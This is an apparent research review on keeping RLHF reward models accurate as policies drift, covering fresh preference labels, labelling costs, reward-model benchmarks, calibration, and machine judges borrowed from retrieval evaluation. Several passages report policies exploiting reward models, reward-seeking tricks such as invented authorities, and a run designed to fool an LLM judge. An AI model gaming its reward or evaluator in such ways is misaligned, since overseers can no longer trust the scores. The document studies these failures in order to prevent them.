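*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its preference models and policies roughly every week with new human labels. To check that the benefit did not come simply from more data, the researchers trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the original dataset. The other used equal parts of the original data, data from the best of several sampled responses, and data from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers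 clearly preferred the second policy.

This experiment is some of the best evidence that fresh human labels are worth having, because both the responses and the labels were new and the amount of data was the same. It doesn't separate freshness from quality, since the later responses also came from better models. It also doesn't show that the old data had become worthless, because a third of the successful mixture was old. The experiment compares keeping all of an old dataset with replacing part of it, which is probably the choice most developers face.

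For Meta's *Llama 2*, annotators supplied new comparisons in weekly batches, eventually more than 1.4 million. The *Llama 2* report says that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it is not exposed to the new policy's responses, so it was important to collect data from the latest model before each new round of training. Meta's researchers also kept public preference datasets in the training mixture for their reward models. They had seen no harm from these datasets and thought the variety might help prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model.

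They also reported a problem with relying too heavily on the newest responses. In one round, they fine-tuned the model only on good responses from the previous round, and it got worse at writing rhyming poetry. They then added the best responses from all earlier rounds. These responses were examples to imitate, not preference pairs, but the result shows that a model can forget a skill when its latest training data contain too little of it.

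Meta separated old and fresh preference data more deliberately when training Llama 3, according to its 2024 report. It ran six rounds of training and collected new human preferences in each. It trained the reward model on all the preference data available, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, which came from the best models of the previous rounds. As Matrenok and colleagues point out, Meta also updated the reference model each round and used a fairly strong penalty, with β at 0.1. In their own experiments, responses from the current model worked better in this setting. Meta's approach also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that old pairs were more useful for training a model to judge responses than for training the policy directly.

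More recently, *CharacterFlywheel* describes a character chat model that had a new version about once a month. Such reports show that repeated labelling is workable and that companies consider it worth the money, even with free datasets available. But a company may also change the base model, prompts, annotator instructions and training method between versions, and any of these could explain an improvement. Companies also need new labels for new features and changed standards, and would have to buy them even if policy drift did no harm.

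### What fresh labels cost

The cost of collecting comparisons depends mainly on how long people spend labelling them. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours collecting about 65,000 comparisons for their main dataset. If "thousands" meant only 2,000 hours, each comparison took a little under two minutes. At two minutes each, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 47,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work for one person. The true figure is probably higher, since many of Llama 2's comparisons involved conversations with several turns.

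Collecting a small set of fresh pairs takes much less work, but still a considerable amount. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* used 11,000 fresh pairs, keeping only those on which three people agreed. If any two of them agreed 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's labellers did, all three would agree on about 60% of pairs. Ending up with 11,000 would then have required labelling roughly 18,500 pairs, or 55,000 judgments. At two minutes each, that is about 1,850 hours, almost a year's work for one person.

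The labeling would have to be repeated because the researchers were regularly improving their pretraining and fine-tuning data, and each new version of their model would have needed another set of its own responses. They considered it too expensive to keep a large dataset up to date, so they developed the perplexity filter. For their model, the filter achieved the same overall win rate as the fresh labels, with some decline on two types of task. Whether avoiding that decline is worth a year of someone's work depends on what the model is for.

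Experts cost more per hour, so researchers are also trying to get more out of each label. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert writes detailed comments on the policy's responses during training, and a weaker model uses them to improve its own scoring. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for the human expert. The researchers measured how many expert reviews it took to close the gap between training on the weaker model's scores and training on the expert's own. They treat training directly on an expert's scores as an upper limit that is too expensive in practice. A choice between two responses records only which one was better, but a written comment can explain why a response is bad, so it may apply to many later responses.

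## Measuring reward models on the current policy's responses

Before paying for new labels, a developer would want to know whether the existing reward model still scores the current policy's responses correctly. Most published tests can't measure this because they use older responses from other models.

### Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it, for a set of labelled pairs that the reward model did not train on, as

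accuracy = (pairs where the chosen response scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs.

The test pairs often come from the same dataset as the training pairs. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested ten language models this way on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from 2022. None reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, until they added features such as response length. The choices in this dataset are clearly hard to predict, but the test didn't measure how well the models predict choices between responses from a 2026 policy.

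*RewardBench* (2024) made such tests comparable by giving every reward model the same prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Newer benchmarks are harder. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles for each prompt, then adapted the prompt so that only one was suitable. The best of 24 reward models picked the right one 49% of the time. Harder prompts keep a benchmark useful as reward models improve, but the responses are still fixed in advance.

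Pairwise accuracy on a preference benchmark leaves out unlabelled responses, much as a condensed list in retrieval removes unjudged documents from the ranking before scoring it. Suppose a reward model judges 80% of familiar pairs correctly but only 50% of pairs of a new kind, and the new kind makes up nine-tenths of what the policy now writes. Its score on a benchmark of familiar pairs is 80%, but its accuracy on the policy's own responses is 53%. The analogy is imperfect because a condensed list starts from the new system's own results, so a researcher can at least count the documents removed. A benchmark with none of the policy's responses doesn't allow such a count.

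### How well benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Benchmark scores predict well how good a reward model is at best-of-n selection. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher scores also picked better answers to mathematics and programming problems. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct and three incorrect responses. Each of 113 reward models also chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned Llama model, to problems from seven other benchmarks. The Pearson correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. If the reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91, but many were closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

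Best-of-16 selection tests only mild drift, since its KL divergence from the original policy is 1.8. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak model to write the responses. When they tried stronger models, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the reward models had fewer incorrect ones to rule out. A developer whose policy has improved may face the same problem.

The benchmark predicted results much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model using PPO with each of 17 reward models, then averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tasks. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO.

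| Reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

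Over all 17 runs, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.72, but this depends entirely on the three deliberately bad reward models. Without them, it is −0.72. Among the nine well-matched reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to the policy. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy, even though Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the same pretrained model.

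The Llama-based reward models did better than all the others on the best-of-16 test, which used the starting policy's responses. Their trouble therefore probably arose as training moved the policy away from its starting point, as one would expect if their scores were less reliable there. This explanation is unconfirmed because the researchers did not measure accuracy on the trained policies' responses, and the two tests used different sets of tasks.

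Bias towards familiar text may also contribute. Using eight models' responses to 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models under 69 kinds of distribution shift and found that they typically prefer unsurprising, low-perplexity responses. A reward model built on Llama might therefore reward a Tulu policy for sounding like Llama.

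Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared reward models' benchmark scores with human votes on the policies trained with them. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 choices that Chatbot Arena users made between responses from 20 models. They selected nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each one label responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. They used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each set of labels, then collected 12,190 votes from Arena users on these policies and three models without this training.

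Accuracy on the human choices best predicted how the policies ranked, with a correlation of 0.77, while the correlation for RewardBench was negative. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers selected this measure after comparing many. The negative correlation is also weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because they chose reward models from near the top of its ranking, where the remaining differences may mean little.

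Frick and colleagues also tested whether each reward model ranked the 20 Arena models in the same order as people did. This measure barely correlated with the quality of the trained policies. Errors on individual responses can cancel out when models are ranked, but they still affect a policy, which trains on differences between individual responses. The reward model's score on its weakest type of prompt predicted policy quality slightly better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness.

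This experiment involved little drift, since the reward models scored only the original model's responses and DPO generated no new ones. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model. Coste and colleagues found a related problem in simulated experiments with small reward models that differed only in their random seed. The model with the worst validation loss did not suffer overoptimization, while others with better losses did.

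### Early tests on shifted responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used a public reward model and the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues. They changed the responses by translating the English text into French, Spanish and German, and kept the human labels.

Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the mismatch:

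calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) · |average confidence in group m − share correct in group m|,

where group m holds nₘ of the N predictions. Suppose a reward model is 90% confident about 100 pairs and gets 70 right, and is 60% confident about another 100 and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is 0.10.

Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, while translating only the responses lowered it to 65.7% and raised the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.200. So changing the responses, as policy drift does, was more harmful than changing the prompts.

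LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When the responses were moderately damaged, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When the damage was severe, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. If drift works similarly, responses that still look fairly ordinary may be more dangerous than very strange ones. But a drifting policy writes fluent text that training has pushed toward high scores, and the researchers did not claim that random edits represent any real shift.

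They also tried to detect shifted responses from the scores alone, using an alarm value of −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) for a pair with scores r₁ and r₂. A translated pair had a higher value than an untranslated one 73% of the time. A threshold that flagged 95% of the translated pairs would also have flagged 71% of the untranslated ones. This may be partly because the alarm value depends on the overall level of the scores for a prompt, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined.

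### Calibration while the policy trains

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured a reward on the policy's own responses throughout training. Their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, practised mathematics problems for 100 steps with 256 responses at each step, giving 25,600 logged responses. The reward came from a 27-billion-parameter language model adapted to answer multiple-choice questions, which gave the probability p that a final answer was correct. They adjusted this probability with two constants,

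reward = σ(a · log[p / (1 − p)] + b),

and fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written. The constants then stayed fixed. For comparison, they trained a second policy with an ordinary language-model judge, built on the same 27-billion-parameter model and calibrated on the same answers. An answer key supplied the truth for both, but neither reward used it.

Over all of training, the calibration error was 0.074 for the adapted model and 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The adapted model's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy at every stage, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it. On a separate set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the policy trained with the adapted model rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key. The policy trained with the ordinary judge reached 75.5%. With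 only one run each, the difference between 76.8% and 75.5% is too small to show that either reward is better.

The two rewards had looked more alike on the fixed set of answers used for fitting, with calibration errors of 0.048 and 0.062. A developer who checked only that set would have missed most of the difference that appeared during training.

Part of the change probably comes from a difference in how often the answers were correct. In the fitting data, 36% were correct, while the policy solved most of its training problems at least half the time. Both rewards scored the policy too low on average. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy only on the 1,758 problems it mostly failed, the error reversed, with an average reward of 0.28 and a true accuracy of 0.17. A reward calibrated at one success rate can therefore become miscalibrated as the policy improves or the developer moves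 to harder problems, even if the policy isn't exploiting the reward.

The study is encouraging, but its evidence on preference data is indirect. The reward model did not learn from preference pairs, the task was mathematics, and the judge was far larger than the policy. Most importantly, an answer key can label 25,600 responses for free, but open-ended preference tasks have none. People would have to supply the labels, so a developer could check only a small sample. Meta ran a similar check for *Llama 2*. Three people rated each answer on a seven-point scale, and the average reward scores followed their ratings well.

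### Scores that stop separating responses

A reward can also stop being useful for training while still being correct. GRPO, the algorithm used in the mathematics experiment, compares several responses to the same prompt, so the policy learns nothing from them if they all get the same score. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this on writing tasks, where a language model scored responses against written criteria. It applied the same two scoring methods to responses from the untrained policy and from one trained for 120 steps with fixed criteria.

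| Scoring method | Training step | Average score | Standard deviation within a prompt | Prompts where all responses score the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist of requirements | 0 | 0.878 | 0.100 | 19% |
| Checklist of requirements | 120 | 0.945 | 0.050 | 53% |
| Graded criteria | 0 | 0.645 | 0.024 | 50% |
| Graded criteria | 120 | 0.785 | 0.038 | 34% |

The checklist became much less useful because the policy had learned to meet most of the requirements. A preference dataset fails in the same way when its rejected responses contain mistakes the policy no longer makes. But the graded criteria separated responses better after training than before, so a fixed scorer does not always become less useful as the policy changes.

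EvoRS revises the scoring system during training. Every five steps, a language model examines recent responses and their scores, diagnoses a fault and proposes several changes. EvoRS tests the changes on the same responses and adopts the best one, or keeps the current system if none improves on it.

In the writing experiments, 7.7% of the untrained policy's responses showed known tricks for gaining reward, such as invented authorities. Training with two kinds of fixed criteria raised this to 13.8% and 14.7%, while EvoRS lowered it to 6.5%. Quality on a writing benchmark differed little between the methods. On role-play, the fixed criteria lowered quality from 60.9 to about 60, and EvoRS raised it to 65.7.

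Li and colleagues then took the final scoring system from an EvoRS run, which included all the corrections made during that run, and used it unchanged to train a new policy from the start. Role-play quality was only 60.6. As with the frozen reward models in the Atari games, a scoring system corrected for one policy's faults may not suit another policy, or even the same policy at an earlier stage.

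Developers can monitor the spread of scores across responses to the same prompt without any labels, but a wide spread doesn't show that the differences in score are meaningful. In the role-play experiments, a rival method had more than twice the variance of EvoRS and the highest rate of reward-seeking tricks. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the differences in score with blind preference rankings for 480 groups of responses. EvoRS agreed with the rankings better than the alternatives did at most stages. Language models did the ranking and the auditing, so the comparison doesn't establish that EvoRS agrees with people.

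### Leaving one model out

If a preference dataset records which model wrote each response, a developer can run the leave-out test suggested earlier without collecting new labels. The developer removes every pair that contains a response from one chosen model and trains a reward model on the rest. The developer then trains a second reward model on the same number of pairs, including half of the removed ones, and tests both reward models on the other half to measure how much accuracy the first one loses.

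The human choices in Preference Proxy Evaluations are suitable for this. The 20 models appear about equally often, so each is in roughly 1,600 of the 16,038 pairs, and setting one model's pairs aside leaves over 14,000 for training. Half of the pairs set aside would give a test set of about 800, or fewer without ties, so each accuracy would have a standard error of around 1.7 percentage points. A small drop in accuracy for one model could be chance, but the average over all 20 would be more reliable.

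Removing a single model may be too weak a test, because the dataset includes five versions of GPT-4 and three of Claude 3. It is safer to remove the whole group, as with near-identical retrieval runs. Removing all five GPT-4 models would eliminate about 45% of the pairs if all pairings are equally common. A developer could also train on responses from older models and test on those from the newest, which is closer to how policies change.

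Chatbot Arena compares responses from different models, so a reward model can do well on its pairs by recognizing the style of the better model. During reinforcement learning, the reward model must usually choose between two responses from the same policy, so the ideal test pairs would contain two responses from the held-out model.

Several published experiments come close to this design. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their reward on four models' answers and tested it on a fifth model's, but they did not fit a second version that included the fifth model's answers, so the effect of leaving them out is unknown. The PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2* evaluated the trained policies but not the reward models' accuracy on those policies' responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons at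 random into two halves and trained a preference model on each, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The model used for training eventually became overconfident about those policies. But the random split gave both preference models the same kinds of response, and the researchers warned that the two might fail in the same way.

A leave-one-model-out test would have the same weakness as the retrieval test it is based on. If all the models in the dataset write alike, the loss will be small however badly the reward model would score a different kind of response. With preference data, the model left out has also never trained against the reward model. The current policy has, so its responses may expose errors that no other model's responses would. A large loss is therefore good evidence that the reward model generalizes poorly, but a small loss is only weak evidence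 that it generalizes well.

Labelling a small sample of the current policy's responses avoids both problems. About 400 pairs are enough to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points, and labelling them takes about 13 hours at two minutes a pair. The same people should also label a similar sample from the old policy, in case their standards have changed. An improved policy's responses may be so close in quality that people disagree about them too, so at least two people should judge each pair, which at least doubles the work. If accuracy has fallen but agreement between annotators has not, the reward model is probably at fault.

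## Machine-made labels for what no human judged

Human labels are expensive, so researchers in both fields have tried using models to supply the missing ones. Retrieval researchers did this well before language models could act as judges.

### A classifier trained on the pool

Büttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, used the judgments in a test collection to train a classifier, which then labelled the documents nobody had judged. They worked with TREC's 2006 terabyte collection, in which assessors had judged about 640 documents for each of 50 topics and found 18% of them relevant. For each topic, the procedure was:

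1. Convert every judged document into a list of word weights.
2. Train a classifier to separate the relevant documents from the others.
3. Apply it to the unjudged documents in a new system's results.
4. Combine its labels with the human ones and compute any ordinary metric.

The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Advanced Topics in Information Retrieval* (2014), a set of lecture slides, describes the two classifiers they tried. One compares a document's word frequencies with those of the known relevant documents and accepts it if the KL divergence is small enough. The other, a support vector machine (SVM), gives each of the million most common terms a weight and accepts a document if

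w · x + b > 0,

where x holds the document's word weights, and training sets w and b. The SVM was more accurate in almost every test.

Büttcher and colleagues compared this method with bpref by running a leave-out test on each of 20 groups and measuring how many places the group's runs moved in the ranking of all 42 runs.

| Metric | Average move, gaps left open | Average move, gaps filled by the SVM |
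|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| bpref | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Precision in the first 20 results | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| nDCG@20 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

When the unjudged documents were left unlabeled, average precision ranked one run 10 places too low, and bpref ranked one 14 places too high. Labeling them with the SVM reduced the largest error to seven places for average precision and five for bpref. A removed group's run had on average 3.4 unjudged documents in its first 20 results, of which only 0.3 were relevant, so ignoring them, as bpref does, inflated the run's score. However, part of the problem was bpref's formula, because RankEff, which also ignores unjudged documents but uses more of the judged nonrelevant ones, moved runs by only 0.9 places without any classifier.

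In a harder test, they deleted every document that only manual runs had found, which removed 28% of the judgments. Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.87 for bpref, and the SVM's labels raised it to 0.92. For precision in the first 20 results, tau rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

Büttcher and colleagues found the method most useful when judgments were plentiful but heavily biased against some systems. A classifier needs many examples. The SVM found 16% of the remaining relevant documents when trained on 5% of the judgments, and 41% when trained on 80%. Bpref works with few judgments but assumes that judgments are missing at random, which is false when they are biased against some systems. The SVM could miss most of the relevant documents and still improve the ranking because few of the unjudged documents were relevant, and it seldom marked the others as relevant.

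Like a reward model, this classifier learns from human labels on old systems' output, then scores the output of new ones. It also becomes less reliable under the same kind of shift. When the SVM trained on a random 80% of the judgments, 81% of the documents it marked as relevant were relevant. That fell to 61% when it trained on documents from automatic runs and labelled those that only manual runs had found. Büttcher and colleagues also foresaw overoptimization, warning that someone might develop a ranking method to match the classifier instead of human judgments.

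### Language models as relevance judges

A classifier of this kind needs human judgments for every topic. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023) tries to work with very few, so that researchers can use collections that would otherwise have too few judgments to be useful. A prompted language model needs no human judgments.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for such judges in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. Their tool, UMBRELA, reproduces a method developed at Microsoft's Bing. It prompts GPT-4o to grade a passage against a query from 0 to 3, considering the searcher's likely intent and the passage's trustworthiness. They tested it during a 2024 TREC track with 77 runs from 19 teams. The queries came from recent Bing searches, so GPT-4o could not have seen the judgments in training.

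TREC assessors judged the full pools for 27 of the queries, with an average of 332 passages each. GPT-4o was more lenient, grading 225 passages per query "related" or higher, compared with the assessors' 157. Even so, the two sets of labels produced similar system rankings, with a tau of 0.89. That is about as high as the agreement between old and new human judges in the 2025 shelf-life study, though on a different collection. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual judgments for ranking systems. They also tried showing assessors only the passages that GPT-4o graded above 0. This cut the assessors' work by about 40%, but the resulting rankings agreed no better with fully manual ones than UMBRELA's did.

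Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined the same data and disagreed. Including poor systems raises tau because they are easy to tell apart. Among the 20 systems that people rated best, tau was only 0.51, so the two evaluations disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Researchers need comparisons among the top systems to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be noise, since there were only 27 queries. Two panels of people would probably also agree less about 20 closely matched systems than about 77 varied ones, but the experiment had no second panel to measure how much less.

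Clarke's team designed one run to rank higher under UMBRELA than under the assessors, and it came fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under the assessors. They collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, then had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs to settle the order. They did not use UMBRELA's own prompt, so keeping a judge's prompt secret would offer little protection against such runs.

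Clarke and Dietz also cite work by Balog and colleagues showing that language-model judges clearly favour rankers built on language models. Because of this bias, a new kind of system that doesn't use a language model could score too low. It would also score too low with pooled human judgments, but for a different reason.

Ian Soboroff of NIST, which runs TREC, has a more basic objection, which Clarke and Dietz quote: "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A model that can decide which documents are relevant can also rank them, so its judgments are just the output of another retrieval system. If those judgments are treated as the truth, no system can score higher than the model, and a better system loses points for correctly disagreeing with it. Suppose A and B are the relevant documents for a topic, but the model marks B and C. A system that returns A and then B is perfect, but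 its average precision according to the model's labels is 0.25. A system that copies the model and returns B and then C gets 1.00, although its true score is 0.50.

The two sides overlap. Soboroff co-authored the UMBRELA study, and both he and Clarke co-authored the 2007 classifier paper. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, Soboroff opposed fully automatic judging but was open to having people and models share the work.

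### Newer results on machine judges

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly confirmed that system rankings remain reliable even when individual labels are not. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) ran the same prompt on other models. On two of three collections, FLAN-T5-large, a small and fairly old model, produced rankings that agreed with human ones almost as well as GPT-4o's did, and on the third its tau was 0.72. If a weak model can do nearly as well as a strong one, high agreement with human rankings across a full set of systems is not a very demanding test of a judge.

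Agreement also depends on the metric. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on Portuguese collections, machine and human labels ranked systems similarly by nDCG but not by precision or recall in the first ten results. It also reports that agreement in the UMBRELA study was lower on single topics than on averages across topics. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes taus of 0.8 and higher as typical but heavy reliance on machine judges as risky. Its aim is to use them only where their confidence is high and leave the other decisions to people.

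*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* is more optimistic. In this JPMorganChase study, GPT-4.1 judged the top 100 documents from 11 systems on each of four collections. GPT-4.1 and human labels put 89–91% of system pairs in the same order by nDCG@10 on three collections and 78% on TREC-COVID, where biomedical experts had made the human judgments. Most disagreements were over pairs that the human judgments could not reliably separate either. GPT-4.1 also made the judgments that removed 19 ranking errors in the experiment with six families of systems. If its labels were also the standard for counting errors, adding those judgments was bound to remove every error.

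Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2007 idea with a better classifier in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*. They started from monoT5, a neural ranking model already trained to score relevance in general, and trained a small set of extra weights for each topic on one assessor's judgments. They deliberately overfit each classifier to one topic and one assessor, whereas ranking models normally have to work on new topics.

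They compared the classifiers with five prompted language models on the 2020 Deep Learning collection. They kept up to 256 human judgments per topic and had each method label the rest. The table shows how well the resulting rankings of systems correlated with those from complete human judgments, averaged over topics. Label agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

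| Source of the missing labels | Correlation, nDCG@10 | Correlation, nDCG@50 | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All counted as not relevant | 0.33 | 0.49 | −0.34 |
| Best language model in each column | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Topic classifier, 128 judgments | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Topic classifier, 256 judgments | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

For the first ten results, the classifiers were at most slightly better than the best language models. They were clearly better at depth 50, where more labels were missing. Gienapp and colleagues measured label agreement over the complete set, including documents the classifiers had trained on, which may have raised the classifiers' agreement figures. Adding eight human judgments to the language models' prompts did not help consistently.

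This test removed judgments at random. Another kept only the judgments for documents from a random selection of runs and had the classifiers label the rest. With judgments from three or four runs, the correlation was still about 0.95. But a few randomly chosen runs can include several kinds of system, so neither test shows how the classifiers would do on documents from a new kind of system. The classifiers were less precise on Robust04, whose news articles are unlike the web passages on which monoT5 was trained.

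Gienapp and colleagues strictly require that nobody use their classifiers to build or train a retrieval system, which would amount to training on the test. Reward models are made for training policies, so developers can't protect them with the same rule. They need some other source of information about the new responses.

### How a policy's new responses get their labels

The simplest replacement for a human annotator is AI feedback. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a general-purpose language model judges which is better, and the pair joins the preference data. The label reflects the judge's own pretraining and whatever human feedback its developer collected, so it can contain information that the old preference dataset lacks. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with fresh AI-labelled pairs, human evaluators preferred the results to those of offline training.

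AI feedback is also cheap. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) spent $60 to label 500 pairs with GPT-4, or 12 cents a pair. A person spending two minutes on each pair would need about 17 hours.

Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), which Lang and colleagues proposed in 2024, retrains the reward model without a person or outside model judging which responses are better. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method samples responses from the current policy and trains the reward model on them. In one version, the reward model learns only to represent the new text better. In the other, it learns from synthetic preference labels that the method adds to the new responses.

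Ackermann and colleagues used the version with synthetic labels as a baseline for their off-policy correction. The table compares this baseline's win rates with those of ordinary PPO, which kept the original reward model.

| Policy and task | PPO | RLP with synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 23.6% |
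| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 60.8% |

RLP did worse in three of the four settings, but this is only moderate evidence against it. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code, so they wrote their own version. For summarization, they trained it on 200,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for PPO. Its results for Pythia summaries also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points over three runs.

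D2PO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, combines a few outside labels with many internal ones. It starts with a policy and a reward model trained on 1,600 labelled pairs, then repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes pairs of responses, and the reward model labels each pair. Singhal and colleagues call these silver labels.
2. The policy trains on the silver-labelled pairs with the DPO loss.
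3. At intervals, the method selects some recent pairs, usually those on which the reward model's two scores are closest, and sends them to a trusted annotator for gold labels.
4. The reward model trains on the gold labels only, while the policy trains on both kinds.

All the new information about preferences enters at step 3, and the silver labels spread it over more responses. The main experiments used 16 to 32 silver labels for every new gold one. In a task where the policy had to use as many words as possible from a hidden list, D2PO needed about 100 new gold labels to reach a score that took 300 without silver labels. It showed no clear advantage on arithmetic. A more realistic chat setting used GPT-4 as the annotator and a budget of 500 new labels. There, D2PO reached higher rewards than the alternatives, but results on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark followed no consistent pattern.

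The reward model's accuracy shows why the gold labels matter. Singhal and colleagues tested a fixed reward model, trained on 50,000 old pairs, on pairs from the current policy. Its accuracy generally fell as the policy trained, at times to about 50%, which is chance. D2PO's reward model had far fewer labels, but its accuracy held up and sometimes improved. When a large public reward model served as the annotator, D2PO's advantage was smaller and appeared mainly early in training. These are some of the few direct measurements of a reward model's accuracy on a drifting policy, though most come from very small models and artificial tasks.

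DIAL uses new responses without labelling them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, built it for cases where people have labelled one kind of text, the source, but not another, the target. A language model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and two smaller networks read that embedding. One, the reward network, gives the response a reward and learns from the labelled source pairs in the usual way. The other, the critic, learns to give source and target responses different scores, while the language model learns to produce embeddings that prevent this. If this succeeds, source and target responses have similar embeddings, and what the reward network learned from the source should apply to the target.

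The difference that the critic measures approximates the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when the two distributions do not overlap. Wu and Choudhury give the bound

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W,

where W is the distance between source and target responses, and K limits how quickly the reward can change from one response to a similar one.

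DIAL worked best when the source and target texts differed only on the surface. With English preference data translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as a reward model trained with labels in those languages. When the source was short passages of argument and the target was long student essays, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58. A reward model trained only on the source reached 0.52, and one trained on labelled essays reached 0.86, so DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap. Wu and Choudhury did not test policy drift, but a policy learning a new way of answering seems more like the shift to essays than the shift to another language.

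Matching the embeddings can even make the reward network score the worse answer higher. In the earlier example, annotators like 200-word answers best, and the old pairs compare 100 words with 200. If the new policy writes answers of 300 and 400 words, one way to match the two sets is to encode only whether each response is the shorter or the longer kind. The reward network then rates the 400-word answer higher, because the longer answer was better in the old pairs, but annotators would choose the 300-word answer 95% of the time. Unlabelled responses show how the policy's writing has changed, but not whether people's preferences follow the same pattern for the new writing.

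### Whether the labels are circular

Suppose a reward model learned everything it knows about preferences from an old dataset D, and it now labels new responses. Let L be its labels and P what people would really prefer. Then

I(P; L | D) = 0,

where the left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the amount that L reveals about P to someone who already has D. It is zero because anyone with D could have computed L without asking anybody. The same holds for a pretrained reward model if one counts its pretraining as part of D. Retraining on such labels can make the reward model more confident about new responses, but it can't correct mistakes that follow from the old data.

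The example about length shows how this can do harm. The old pairs required only that a + 3b = 1, which left the curve r = aℓ + bℓ² undetermined. The straight-line reward model gave 300 words a 73% chance of beating 200. If it labels new pairs at that rate, the curve must also satisfy a + 5b = 1, which gives a = 1 and b = 0. This makes the curve the same straight line and removes the uncertainty that a developer might have taken as a warning.

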